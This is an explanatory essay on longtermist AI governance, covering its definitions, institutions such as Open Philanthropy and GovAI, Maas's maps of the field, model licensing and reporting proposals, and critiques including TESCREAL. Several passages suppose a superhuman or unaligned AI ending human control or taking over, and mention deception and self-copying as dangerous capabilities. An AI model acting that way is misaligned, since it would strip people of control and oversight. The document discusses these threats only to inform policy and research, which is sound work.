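# Longtermist AI governance: the framing, its origins and its critics

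## How the long-term future became an aim of AI governance

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. Longtermist AI governance is the part of this work that people do out of concern for AI's effects on the very long-term future. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022), a short guide for newcomers, distinguishes the two by motive alone, so if two civil servants drafted the same clause of a bill, only one of them might be doing longtermist AI governance.

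In practice, people use the label for a subject and a community as well as a motive. The subject is AI powerful enough to change the course of history. The community is a fairly small set of researchers and funders, many of them close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The three are easy to confuse because they developed together, and the motive is the least familiar of them.

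### What longtermists believe

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. Until then, as MacAskill recalled in *'Longtermism'* (2019), the usual phrase was something like "people interested in x-risk reduction". X-risk, short for existential risk, is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Under his first definition, the most important thing about any action was its effect on the very long-run future. He moved to a weaker claim because he thought most people would find it attractive and the stronger one unintuitive. Since 2021 he has used the word for the view that making the long-term future go better is one of today's key moral priorities. Strong longtermism is the view that it is *the* key moral priority.

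Longtermists have in mind thousands or even millions of years, whereas most appeals to think long-term, such as those about climate change, concern decades or perhaps a century, as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad point out in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

In ordinary policy analysis, economists typically give future welfare less weight simply because it is in the future, at a rate of something like 1.5% a year. MacAskill wanted a definition of longtermism that ruled this out. At that rate, a year of the world's life *t* years from now counts for 1/1.015^*t* of a year today, and the sum over all future years is 1/0.015, or about 67. If population and living standards stayed at today's level, the entire future, however long, would therefore count for no more than about 67 present years. Without the discount, a million future years would count for a million present years.

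A longtermist need not accept everything that sum implies. MacAskill leaves room for special obligations to one's own children or society, and he says that the strong versions of longtermism also require consequentialism, expected utility theory, and a future that is both very big and open to influence. He also separates longtermism from concern about existential risk. Someone who thinks extinction this century is likely and preventable can want to prevent it purely for the sake of people now alive. A longtermist may care less about extinction than about which political institutions exist before a value lock-in, an event after which one set of values persists for an extremely long time.

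### From a grant-maker's bet to a research field

The term "transformative AI" predates the term "longtermism". In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who was then running the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution (*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky, 2016). According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

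Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more concrete test, which AI could pass in any of these ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It could drive the transition directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

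A system need not be conscious or generally capable to qualify. One that was good only at science would qualify if it sped science up enough.

Open Philanthropy sets a very high bar for calling AI "transformative", and readers kept missing this. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blamed the misunderstanding on loose talk of a "4th industrial revolution". To show how high the bar is, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On these charts, the change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than the changes from the Black Death and both world wars.

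Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. He called this figure moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would arrive at 1% or more. He first looked at surveys of experts. The most useful one implied a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean), but he thought the respondents had answered off the cuff. He gave more weight to long conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whose attempt to list the core open problems in AI had not produced a clearly long list. He disclosed that they were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and warned that they were not a representative sample. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic.) The estimate dates from spring 2016, when AlphaGo beat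 Lee Sedol at Go, and is not current.

In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would devote more senior staff time to AI risk that year than to any other cause. Open Philanthropy chose causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability (whether work on them could achieve anything). Tractability had long been his main reservation, since advanced AI might be a century away. He changed his mind partly because a real chance that it would arrive within 20 years made early work less likely to be wasted, and partly because researchers had shown him technical problems they could start on immediately.

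Karnofsky was much warier about policy. He thought that government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, and he worried that people paid to discuss misuse of AI would have an incentive to stir up demand for regulation. He also had reservations about an "echo chamber" in which close advisors and effective altruists reinforced his view of the cause. His argument does not use longtermism as a premise. He mentioned damage that might be permanent, but the harm to people already alive would be reason enough to worry about a global catastrophe within 20 years.

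The research programme came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Nick Bostrom had written *Superintelligence*. The political scientist Allan Dafoe published an agenda there in August 2018. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) distinguished the new field from AI safety. Safety researchers ask how to build the technology, while governance researchers ask about the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. Dafoe imagined that, a year from now, a leading AI lab sees a way to reach superhuman ability in areas such as persuasion, cyber-operations or AI research itself, with a big push of six to 24 months. Nobody knows which abilities will come first or how to make them safe. He asked what the lab and the governments around it should do, and what they would need to have prepared.

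Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe: totalitarian rule that AI makes robust, war between great powers, superhuman systems with the wrong values, and a slow erosion of values under competition. Only one of these involves AI that works against its makers' intentions. He treated all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. Externalities are a standard reason for public policy, and his only unusual step was to count harms to later generations too.

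He sorted the research into clusters, using the analogy of building a city. Work on the technical landscape is like learning the price and strength of steel, and work on AI politics is like understanding the quarrels among developers, residents and businesses. Work on ideal governance is like drawing the master plan.

Dafoe also defined transformative AI more broadly than Karnofsky had, as any AI that could bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. He reasoned that the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary, and that a wider definition would let his researchers join the broader conversation about AI's effects, though he admitted that it might dilute their efforts. He said he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who put extreme stakes first, including many effective altruists. He focused on extreme risks because those readers did, and he cautioned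 that such risks were not necessarily probable.

Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, in the same year. GovAI says it grew out of a Yale research group of 2016 and an Oxford programme of 2017. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe put its size at "almost a dozen". GovAI left Oxford and became an independent nonprofit in 2021, when Dafoe took a senior post at DeepMind and the university would not let him hold both positions. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Centre for the Governance of AI*, lists nearly $3 million in funding from Open Philanthropy by July 2022.

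By 2022 the field was large enough for Clarke to map it as a spectrum of work. The spectrum starts with strategy research, which aims for what Muehlhauser had called "strategic clarity" by identifying goals that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. Tactics research then turns those goals into plans. Next come drafting policies, advocating for them and implementing them, with field-building alongside. Clarke guessed that around 60 people were working on AI governance out of concern for the very long term.

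That number is uncertain because nobody can tell from a policy paper what motivated it. One reader objected in a comment on the post that very few people at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank on Clarke's lists, worked from anything like a longtermist view, while most or all of the staff at the Future of Humanity Institute and on Open Philanthropy's AI team did. Clarke agreed. Matthijs Maas later proposed a definition based on subject instead of motive, which avoids this problem.

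### What became of the institutions

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that it now works with many donors besides Good Ventures, that outsiders confused it with better-known organisations, and that the radical transparency behind the word "Open" had not worked at a larger scale. Coefficient Giving kept the same criteria for choosing causes.

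Coefficient Giving now funds work on transformative AI for two quite different reasons. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, continued its earlier agenda by seeking projects that reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A second call in 2026 offered $10–30 million for work on global health and well-being "in an Era of Transformative AI", with particular attention to people in low- and middle-income countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

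GovAI has broadened too. According to its recruitment page, GovAI "was founded to help humanity navigate the transition" to advanced AI. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the mission as helping "decision-makers" do so. The research staff grew from 11 to 17 in 2025. They studied biological risk and the regulation of leading AI developers, but also whether data centres cost less to build in the United Arab Emirates and how much AI tools speed up legal work. Both longtermists and people unfamiliar with longtermism could defend studying each of these topics. The director, Ben Garfinkel, recalls that the founders' premise was speculative ten years ago, when the most impressive AI systems "were more or less toys". At the start of 2026 he wrote that the transformation had begun and that the question was how decision-makers could shape it.

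### Dafoe's case for the work

Two years after the agenda, Dafoe (2020) made the argument directly to longtermists in *AI Governance*, an essay with the same main title. The essay began with the scenario that brings many of them to the subject, a single AI agent far more capable than any human. Intelligence matters for wealth, military power and solving problems generally, so such an agent could end human control or human existence. Dafoe cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These figures are Ord's considered judgments, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

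Dafoe accepted that superintelligence would be sufficient for existential risk but denied that it was necessary, and he described two other views of AI. In the "AI ecology" view, no single agent dominates. Many systems interact, some more like services or corporations than minds, and together they outperform humans at the tasks that matter without any single moment of takeover. In the other, AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, that can change wages, policing, markets and warfare even if no individual system is very impressive. He thought most economists and policy analysts held something close to this view.

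These pictures imply different priorities. If superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and suddenly, effort should concentrate on the few groups that might build it. If the danger is spread over many scenarios, existing institutions matter more, and the field needs people who understand them. Dafoe gave weight to all three pictures and wanted a broad portfolio. He hoped longtermists would build a "Metropolis" with dense links to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an "Island".

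Dafoe also thought that the usual talk of misuse and accidents missed what he called structural risks. Misuse and accidents have a culprit, or at least somebody who could have stepped in just before the harm. But the combustion engine led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and it is hard to find anyone whose better behaviour would have prevented them. He described several ways structural risks could lead to lasting harm even without a rogue AI.

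One risk involves nuclear weapons. Countries deter attack by keeping some weapons that an enemy cannot find and destroy. Better undersea sensors and automated analysis of satellite images could make those weapons easier to find, giving both sides reason to fear a first strike or consider launching one. Another risk comes from shifts of power between states. A rising country cannot credibly promise to go easy on its rival once it is stronger, so the rival may prefer to fight now. AI could also make human labour less valuable and surveillance cheap, so that rulers no longer depend on the people they rule. Dafoe thought that, in the extreme case, this could lead to stable global totalitarianism.

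Value erosion, as he called it, happens through competition. Suppose each firm or state can gain an edge by giving up a little of something people care about, such as privacy or safety. Those that refuse fall behind, and the lower standard becomes the starting point for the next round. They may all end up with an outcome that none of them wanted.

Some of these routes support a longtermist conclusion better than others. Longtermists look for effects that last, as permanent totalitarian rule or the spread of competitors with bad values would. People can recover from a war or a decade of bad politics, terrible as these are. For many of the other routes, Dafoe relied on the idea of a risk factor, something that raises existential risk indirectly. If democracies lose the ability to deliberate, for instance, they will handle advanced AI worse when it comes. He compared this with cancer, where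 policies against smoking can do more good than chemotherapy. The analogy is reasonable, though the effect of smoking on cancer is easier to measure than the effect of weaker democratic deliberation on existential risk.

Dafoe thought that about 80% of the value of funding AI governance research lay in building expertise, training junior researchers, forming connections, and developing credible people whom leaders will listen to. This was a rough personal estimate, which he did not derive. The remaining fifth came from written answers to important questions. He called funding research for such answers the product model, which resembles funding vaccine research to get a vaccine.

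Dafoe's supporting example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard to see the danger of an arms race early. But what happened in 1945 and 1946 depended on Soviet–American bargaining, technical details and the quirks of a few officials, none of which anyone planning in 1913 could have anticipated. Dafoe expected any detailed blueprint for international control of AI to fail in the same way if it was drafted many years in advance. He thought it was better to have informed, trusted people ready when the moment came. In a footnote he allowed that the product model becomes more appropriate as problems grow urgent and require written solutions. Much of GovAI's recent output, such as its frameworks for independent reviews of AI companies' safety commitments, fits that description.

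Near the start of the essay, Dafoe remarked that the field is plainly valuable whether one cares mainly about present policy or the long-term future. He did not argue the point at length, but the reasons are easy to supply. Competition policy, arms control and labour law all now have to deal with the same technology, and specialists in each can learn from the others. Even the case for addressing extreme risks does not depend on distant generations. If Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is cut a hundredfold to 1 in 1,000, and the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, the expected toll is still about eight million deaths.

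### An example: reporting large training runs

A law could require any company that trains an AI model with more than a set amount of computation to report the run and its safety test results to a regulator. Clarke includes government monitoring of AI development among the policies that people in the field work on. To inform such rules, researchers at GovAI have forecast how many models will pass various computation thresholds through 2028.

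An ordinary regulator would want to know what harm the reports help to prevent, what they cost the companies, and whether the threshold covers the right firms. A longtermist has good reason to ask the same questions, but would probably want the design to go further in several places.

A duty to report that begins when a product goes on sale comes too late for the lab in Dafoe's scenario, where the critical months fall before any release. Longtermists would want reports before and during training. They would also want the duty to cover models that a company keeps for its own use, especially for AI research, even though there are no customers to protect.

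A longtermist would also care about who can read the reports and who oversees their use, more than the law's immediate purpose seems to require. Dafoe warned that governments' mere belief in AI's great military potential could set off a race, and a report of a breakthrough can create that belief. A government that alone knows what every lab can do also gains power over its own citizens. Longtermists might also ask for records that foreign inspectors could one day check, in case states later agree on limits. Dafoe wanted to put mechanisms with long-term importance in place early, "while the stakes are relatively low".

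Finally, they would want a law that is easy to change. A numerical threshold fixed in statute will become outdated as developers learn to do more with less computation, and Clarke cautions against policies that constrain later policies. A longtermist might even accept a rather weak duty if it gave the regulator staff who understood the technology.

An ordinary regulator would recognise nearly all of these concerns, and a longtermist differs mostly in how much weight to give them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, likewise describe their list of policy aims as considerations that deserve "extra weight" in long-term AI policy. The difference in weight can be large. Suppose the duty lowers the chance of a catastrophe that ends human history by one in a million. For an analyst who discounts at 1.5% a year, the future is worth 67 years of the present,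 so the law's expected benefit is about 35 minutes of the whole world's life. For a longtermist who expects a million more years at the present population, it is a full year. However, nobody knows how to establish the one-in-a-million figure, and the same multiplication applies to any chance that the law makes matters worse. A longtermist who accepts this calculation therefore has to worry about a badly designed reporting duty far more than the ordinary regulator does.

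## Matthijs Maas's map of the field and his broader definition

In October and November 2023, the Legal Priorities Project, now the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), published two long reports by Matthijs Maas, a specialist in international law who had earlier worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Advanced AI Governance* reviews the literature on research and policy proposals, and *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects the field's terms and definitions. In both, Maas preferred the name "advanced AI governance" and defined it without mentioning the distant future.

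### How the map works

The first part of the review covers work that clarifies the problem by estimating what Maas calls strategic parameters, the features of the world that determine which policies would help. Technical parameters include when advanced AI will arrive and how it might do harm. Deployment parameters concern who will build it and where the chips, data and researchers are. Governance parameters include existing law, public opinion and the state's ability to enforce new rules.

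The second part covers options. A key actor is a person or institution whose decisions will strongly affect the outcome, a lever is a tool that actor can use, and a pathway is a way for others to get the actor to use the lever. For example, if a think tank tries to persuade a parliament to ban a product, the parliament is the key actor, the ban is the lever and persuasion is the pathway. The third part covers prescriptions, from general theories of change to concrete proposals.

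In 2023, Maas found more organised work on the problem than on proposals. He also estimated, from impression rather than a count, that he had captured at most about 70% of the research on many of these questions, and probably less, because much of it was unpublished.

### Who should license large models?

One question can show what the map is good for: who should license large AI models?

Licensing large models makes sense only if larger models are more dangerous, and whether they are is a technical question. If companies reach advanced AI by training familiar kinds of system with more computation and data, a licensing body can find them by their computing power. But if the next step needs a scientific breakthrough, the danger might come from a small team without a big computing budget. Licensing also depends on deployment. National agencies could license nearly all such models if only a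 few companies in one or two countries can train them, but not if the chips and skills spread widely.

Maas lists disputes about how to define AI, tensions between groups of experts, and weak state capacity as barriers to governance. An agency that cannot hire people who understand the models, for example, may end up approving whatever the companies submit. Maas also discusses precedents, counting the US Federal Communications Commission's power to license broadcasters among the successes and citing undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic as a warning.

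The second part of the map includes actors who could handle licensing. A legislature can set up a licensing regime, and an expert agency can then write rules, settle disputes and enforce decisions. Private regulators could also do this work, and the map includes operating licences among the levers of the industry that supplies the computing power. Someone who wants a legislature to act can brief its members on the technology, or argue by analogy with an industry that already needs licences.

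Two proposals in the third part answer the question quite differently. One would regulate frontier developers through safety standards, compulsory registration and reporting, and a way to make companies comply. The other would create an International AI Organization to certify whole countries. States could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Maas lists his proposals "without comparison or prioritization", so the map clarifies the question without answering it. To answer it, a reader needs estimates of the parameters and a view of which harms the licence should prevent.

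### What the licence would cover

The agency would also need a legal definition of the models it licenses. In the concepts report, Maas reviewed 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorted them into four groups. Terms in one group, such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), describe the form of the system. A second group describes the route to it, such as brain emulation, and a third describes its effects on society, as "transformative AI" does. The last group describes critical capabilities, such as the ability to deceive people or to copy itself.

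People define AI to build it, to study its effects or to regulate it, so Maas does not look for a single correct term. "Transformative AI" is fine for studying effects but poor for regulation. An agency may be unable to tell whether a model has transformed society until people have used it throughout the economy, which is too late to decide whether to license it. Maas thinks the terms in the capability group are the most promising for regulators, though many still need workable tests.

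Even the popular term "frontier model" has at least three meanings. It can mean a model that took more than a set amount of computation to train, a model about as capable as the best existing ones, or a model with specific dangerous abilities. Maas sees a problem with each. Computation is an unstable proxy for danger. Regulators would have to keep updating a definition based on the best models, and a harmful model can escape the rules once better ones overtake it. Nobody has settled how to test for dangerous abilities in advance.

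Legislators have picked bad proxies before. In the 1990s, US export controls defined "high-performance computers" by a fixed speed, and officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically placing them in orbit.

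### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Maas has defined the field in two ways. In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, a series of posts he began on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, he defined "long-term AI governance" as the study and shaping of governance systems that affect AI "in ways that positively shape societal outcomes into the long-term future". The 2023 reports keep the first half of that definition almost word for word, but the aim is now to "help the world choose the role of advanced AI systems in its future" and to navigate the transition to that world.

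Maas's new definition drops the long-term future and the word "positively", and refers instead to a choice the world makes. He no longer says what would make that choice a good one or how far ahead anyone should look, so a government that cared only about the next thirty years could adopt the definition unchanged.

Strictly, neither version mentions motives, whereas Clarke's definition in *The longtermist AI governance landscape* depends on them. The 2022 version defines the field by effects, so a legislator who never thought past the next election would be doing long-term AI governance if her bill happened to improve the distant future, and a longtermist whose bill backfired would not. Nobody can check today whether a bill will have that effect, so Maas lost little by dropping this criterion.

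This definition makes the field much larger. A labour economist who studies automation, or a competition lawyer who wants to know which firms will control advanced AI, can belong to it without having any opinion about people in the distant future. Maas says in the review that he wants to avoid "restrictive boundary policing", and that what matters is whether research helps with part of the problem. He includes work on nuclear arms control and aviation safety by people who may never have thought about AI.

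However, his rule is better for choosing what to include in a bibliography than for deciding who belongs to the field. One criterion includes work on today's AI if at least some of its authors are interested in what it implies for future systems, so the rule again depends on motives, though more weakly. Another includes work that "the advanced AI governance community" could learn from, which assumes that the community is already defined. Under that criterion, a historian of air traffic control can be in the bibliography without belonging to the community.

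Maas's broader definition does fit existing grantmaking. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) defined the field by its longtermist motivation. Yet he reported that the vast majority of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, which he oversaw, had supported people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism. His definition therefore includes Open Philanthropy's grantmaking but excludes the work of most of its AI governance grantees.

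Changing only the label makes much less difference. In an appendix to the concepts report, Maas gives "transformative AI governance" and "long-term AI governance" the same definition, which covers any AI that could affect the long-term future. The Forum series now has "Transformative" in its title, but its introduction still discusses "Long-term AI Governance". Maas's appendix lists "longtermist AI governance" separately, with three definitions, two of which depend on motive.

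### Clarity, consensus and coherence

In 2022, Maas criticized the field as at least partly pre-paradigmatic, a term for a young discipline whose members have not settled on common questions and methods. He said that its key terms were uncertain, that many researchers did not know what others were working on or assuming, and that it lacked strategic clarity about which intermediate goals or policies to pursue. He wrote as a member of the field who wanted it to succeed, and he did not say that its concerns were mistaken.

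Muehlhauser had described much the same problem a year earlier, while trying to make grants. After hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans, he found very little agreement on which intermediate goals would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower existential risk, and he suspected there was less agreement than a few years before.

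He named two other bottlenecks. The first was a shortage of longtermists. He estimated that only a few thousand people in the world were primarily longtermists, based on a survey in which 40% of effective altruists put the long-term future first and a figure of about 6,500 active effective altruists. The second was the difficulty of framing research questions that people without a longtermist perspective could usefully answer. Clearer goals would have eased the shortage, since Open Philanthropy could then have funded anyone who pursued those goals well, whatever they thought about the distant future.

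Maas distinguished strategic clarity from strategic consensus and strategic coherence. Strategic clarity means having a grounded theory of change, with a detailed model of the technology and the politics and a route from present action to a good outcome. Strategic consensus means that nearly everyone has the same theory. Strategic coherence means only that different groups' efforts do not badly interfere with each other. Maas thought it might even be preferable for several groups to have different sound plans, so long as the plans did not conflict. But the field needs at least one clear plan before it can act for the long term.

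Maas sorted views into fifteen "strategic perspectives", the last a placeholder for ideas he had missed. People acting on different perspectives could well work against each other. The "partisan" view is that people should pick a champion and help it build transformative AI first, while the "coalitional" view is that they should support a joint programme to avoid a race. If one group helps an American lab pull ahead while another asks China to join a common project, each makes the other's job harder.

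A reader objected that the community should do more or less all of these things. Maas agreed that a portfolio of approaches suited the present uncertainty and said it was his own default. But he expected some approaches to clash once people took firmer positions, for example over whether to talk to policymakers explicitly about AGI. He said he would switch to delaying or preventing advanced AI if the chance of making it safe looked extremely low.

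Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues take up the same task in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They compare nine broad plans for avoiding AI takeover, war and extreme concentration of power, and ask which policies suit each one. Better cybersecurity at AI companies suits almost all the plans. Widening America's lead over China looks less valuable in plans that try to preserve an international balance of power. People who disagree about strategy can therefore start with cybersecurity, but they will eventually have to address their disagreement about China.

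### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Some of the disagreement comes from labels. People commonly divide AI policy into a near-term camp, concerned with problems such as biased algorithms, and a long-term camp concerned with far more capable systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that this merges four questions, each a matter of degree:

- Capabilities: does the work concern today's AI or much more advanced AI?
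- Impacts: does it concern effects now or far in the future?
- Certainty: how well do researchers understand those effects?
- Extremity: how large are they?

Near-term AI capabilities can easily have long-term impacts. Today's algorithms, for example, might entrench inequality for generations. Researchers who think in terms of two camps can overlook such effects, and Prunkl and Whittlestone chose to work on these questions mainly because others had neglected them.

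The two-camp picture also leads people to misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and argued that it was therefore not a threat. Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed superhuman AI was imminent. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether work on the risk was important and feasible yet.

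Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, add that the labels are inaccurate and can be insulting. Discrimination, which is labelled a near-term problem, will persist for the foreseeable future, while loss of control over AI may cause serious harm within a decade. Calling people "near-term" can suggest that they are short-sighted, while "long-term" can sound flattering.

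But better labels would not end the dispute. As Bristow and colleagues describe it, one side expects that people will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while the other thinks the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future. The sides also tend to have different values, with one wanting to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, and the other giving priority to the worst off.

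People who cannot agree on reasons may still agree on policies. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties set aside a theoretical dispute because it looks intractable and they share an urgent practical problem. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. In AI policy, they suggest limits on tools that authorities can use to shape what people see and believe. One supporter might object to surveillance and manipulation today, while another might fear that such tools will one day lock in a single set of values. They see similar room for agreement on military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research.

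Their main worry is that policymakers who watch experts quarrel will treat them as rival interest groups. In 2003, a public debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley helped reduce nanotechnology to a caricature. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. These cases suggest that unity mattered, but three or four examples cannot show how much.

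Stix and Maas acknowledge several weaknesses in this kind of agreement. It may break down suddenly, since nobody has examined where the parties' reasons diverge. It is also a stopgap, and parties who settle quickly on one policy may never have the conversation that would have led them all to a better one. If they are careless, they may agree only on a vague principle, such as responsible development, when they should have specified a certification scheme and its tests. The approach also assumes that AI policy is urgent, which some people dispute.

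### Does the broader definition settle the dispute?

In the concepts report, Maas quotes Dafoe's view that the field "should be inclusive to heterogenous motivations and perspectives", because any discipline may supply the missing piece of a problem. Maas does not ask researchers to choose one framing. This seems right for a literature review, since a good study of licensing is useful whatever its author thinks about future generations.

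Agreeing on priorities is harder. Suppose that people with very different motives agree to create the licensing agency, but it can afford to test each model thoroughly for only one kind of harm. One official wants to know whether the model discriminates against poor applicants for jobs and loans. Another wants to know whether it could build its own successors without supervision. Both concerns fall within Maas's definition, which provides no basis for choosing between them. The charge that long-term concerns crowd out present harms is about how to spend limited budgets like this one.

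The disagreement is mostly no longer visible in the broader definition. This is a drawback, because readers could at least learn from a motive-based label why someone might give heavy weight to a small chance of permanent disaster. Prunkl and Whittlestone advise researchers to state such assumptions openly. They praise Dafoe's 2018 agenda for stating its focus on extreme risks, though they would have liked him to give more of his reasons.

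In Maas's defence, a definition based on motives would not settle the officials' argument either, because two officials with the same values would still disagree if one thought uncontrollable AI likely and the other thought it nearly impossible. Maas had also planned to set out each perspective's assumptions in the Forum series, including those of sceptics who deny that long-term effects should take ethical priority. The series appears to have stalled after its second post, although he told a reader that he would continue it as a longer report.

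The new definition is not entirely neutral, either. Maas warns in the concepts report that terms such as "AGI" can make a technology sound inevitable and distract from the question of whether to build it. In his own definition, the word "choose" leaves that question open, but "transition" partly implies that the technology will be built. He also describes many of the field's communities as united by the view that shaping AI's impacts is and should be a significant global priority. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype would not share that view, but could still contribute a useful study of licensing.

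Unlike a bibliography or a conference, a grant-maker with a fixed budget has to rank harms, and its applicants are better off if it publishes the ranking and explains it.

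## Objections to the framing's values and legitimacy

Once a grant-maker publishes its ranking, people can dispute the values behind it and question anyone's right to apply them. Longtermists have heard such objections from computer scientists who study discrimination, civil-society groups and US defence officials, and also from people who fear human extinction as much as they do.

### A family tree that leads back to eugenics

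The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres, a former longtermist, calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human beings, and Extropians were the first to organise around that aim. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself far beyond human ability, cosmists hope to remake the universe, and rationalists try to reason better.

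In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres traces transhumanism back to eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to change populations by influencing who had children. Some of them came to think a superior species might be possible, not just better humans, and so developed transhumanism. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a method other than breeding. Bostrom is a link between this history and AI governance, since he took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, led the Future of Humanity Institute and first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms.

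Gebru and Torres also argue that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their 2024 paper by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded. They argue that the movement's members therefore build systems that harm marginalised groups, and use the language of safety to evade accountability. *Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 paper on anti-Black racism, applies the thesis to AI safety and adds that fear of an apocalypse has spurred believers to build the technology first.

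In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that longtermist ideas came before the effective altruism movement. Longtermism is usually described as a late branch of that movement, which grew out of Peter Singer's 1972 argument about global poverty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who ran blogs on rationality and AI, wrote about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill named the movement. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that reducing risks to the colonisation of space should be our top moral priority. Crary finds it unsurprising that technology billionaires admired longtermism, because its ideas had circulated in Silicon Valley for decades and let an AI company present its business as philanthropy.

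Her other criticism, which does not depend on where the ideas came from, is that effective altruists take the economic system as given and look for the largest measurable return on a donation. But people often cannot recognise an injustice without knowing the history of the institution behind it, and a comparison of total well-being leaves that history out.

Defenders usually reply that an idea's origins have no bearing on its truth. *Against TESCREALISM* jokes that, by the critics' reasoning, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist. The reply is right about arguments whose premises anyone can inspect. For example, a reader who has never heard of the Extropians can still check how many expected deaths a given chance of extinction implies.

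The origins of a judgment matter more when people take it on trust. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from unaligned AI, for example, deserves only as much weight as his judgment does. If the people who agree with him got their expectations from the same few blogs and mailing lists, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently. A history of the movement can reveal such shared influences, but it can't provide a better estimate.

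Critics can also use the framing's history to identify assumptions it may have inherited. Bostrom's early definition of existential risk covered threats to humanity's chance of becoming posthuman, and few voters would consider failing to become posthuman a catastrophe. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* concedes many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer versions of longtermism, especially Ord's, avoid them.

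Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, finds the label useful for a related reason. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape much of the future. Outsiders can easily miss these shared premises. But people who share them don't necessarily share an ideology, and Brennan points out that some effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

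The charge of racism is a separate, factual claim. Torres has collected examples, such as leading longtermists who approvingly cite Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. These examples do not show how common such views are, but a grant-maker should still worry about them, because people who hold them may not notice whom a policy harms. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition* dismisses the equation of transhumanism with eugenics as "farcical", but accepts that it is more reasonable to worry that some proposed paths to safety could worsen inequality.

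By September 2026 Torres was writing largely about the movement's conduct. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist and cryptocurrency billionaire serving 25 years in prison, and warns that Anthropic's stock-market listing will bring the movement billions more. Scandals are a good reason to ask whether a movement should have so much money and influence, but they do not change the probability of an AI catastrophe.

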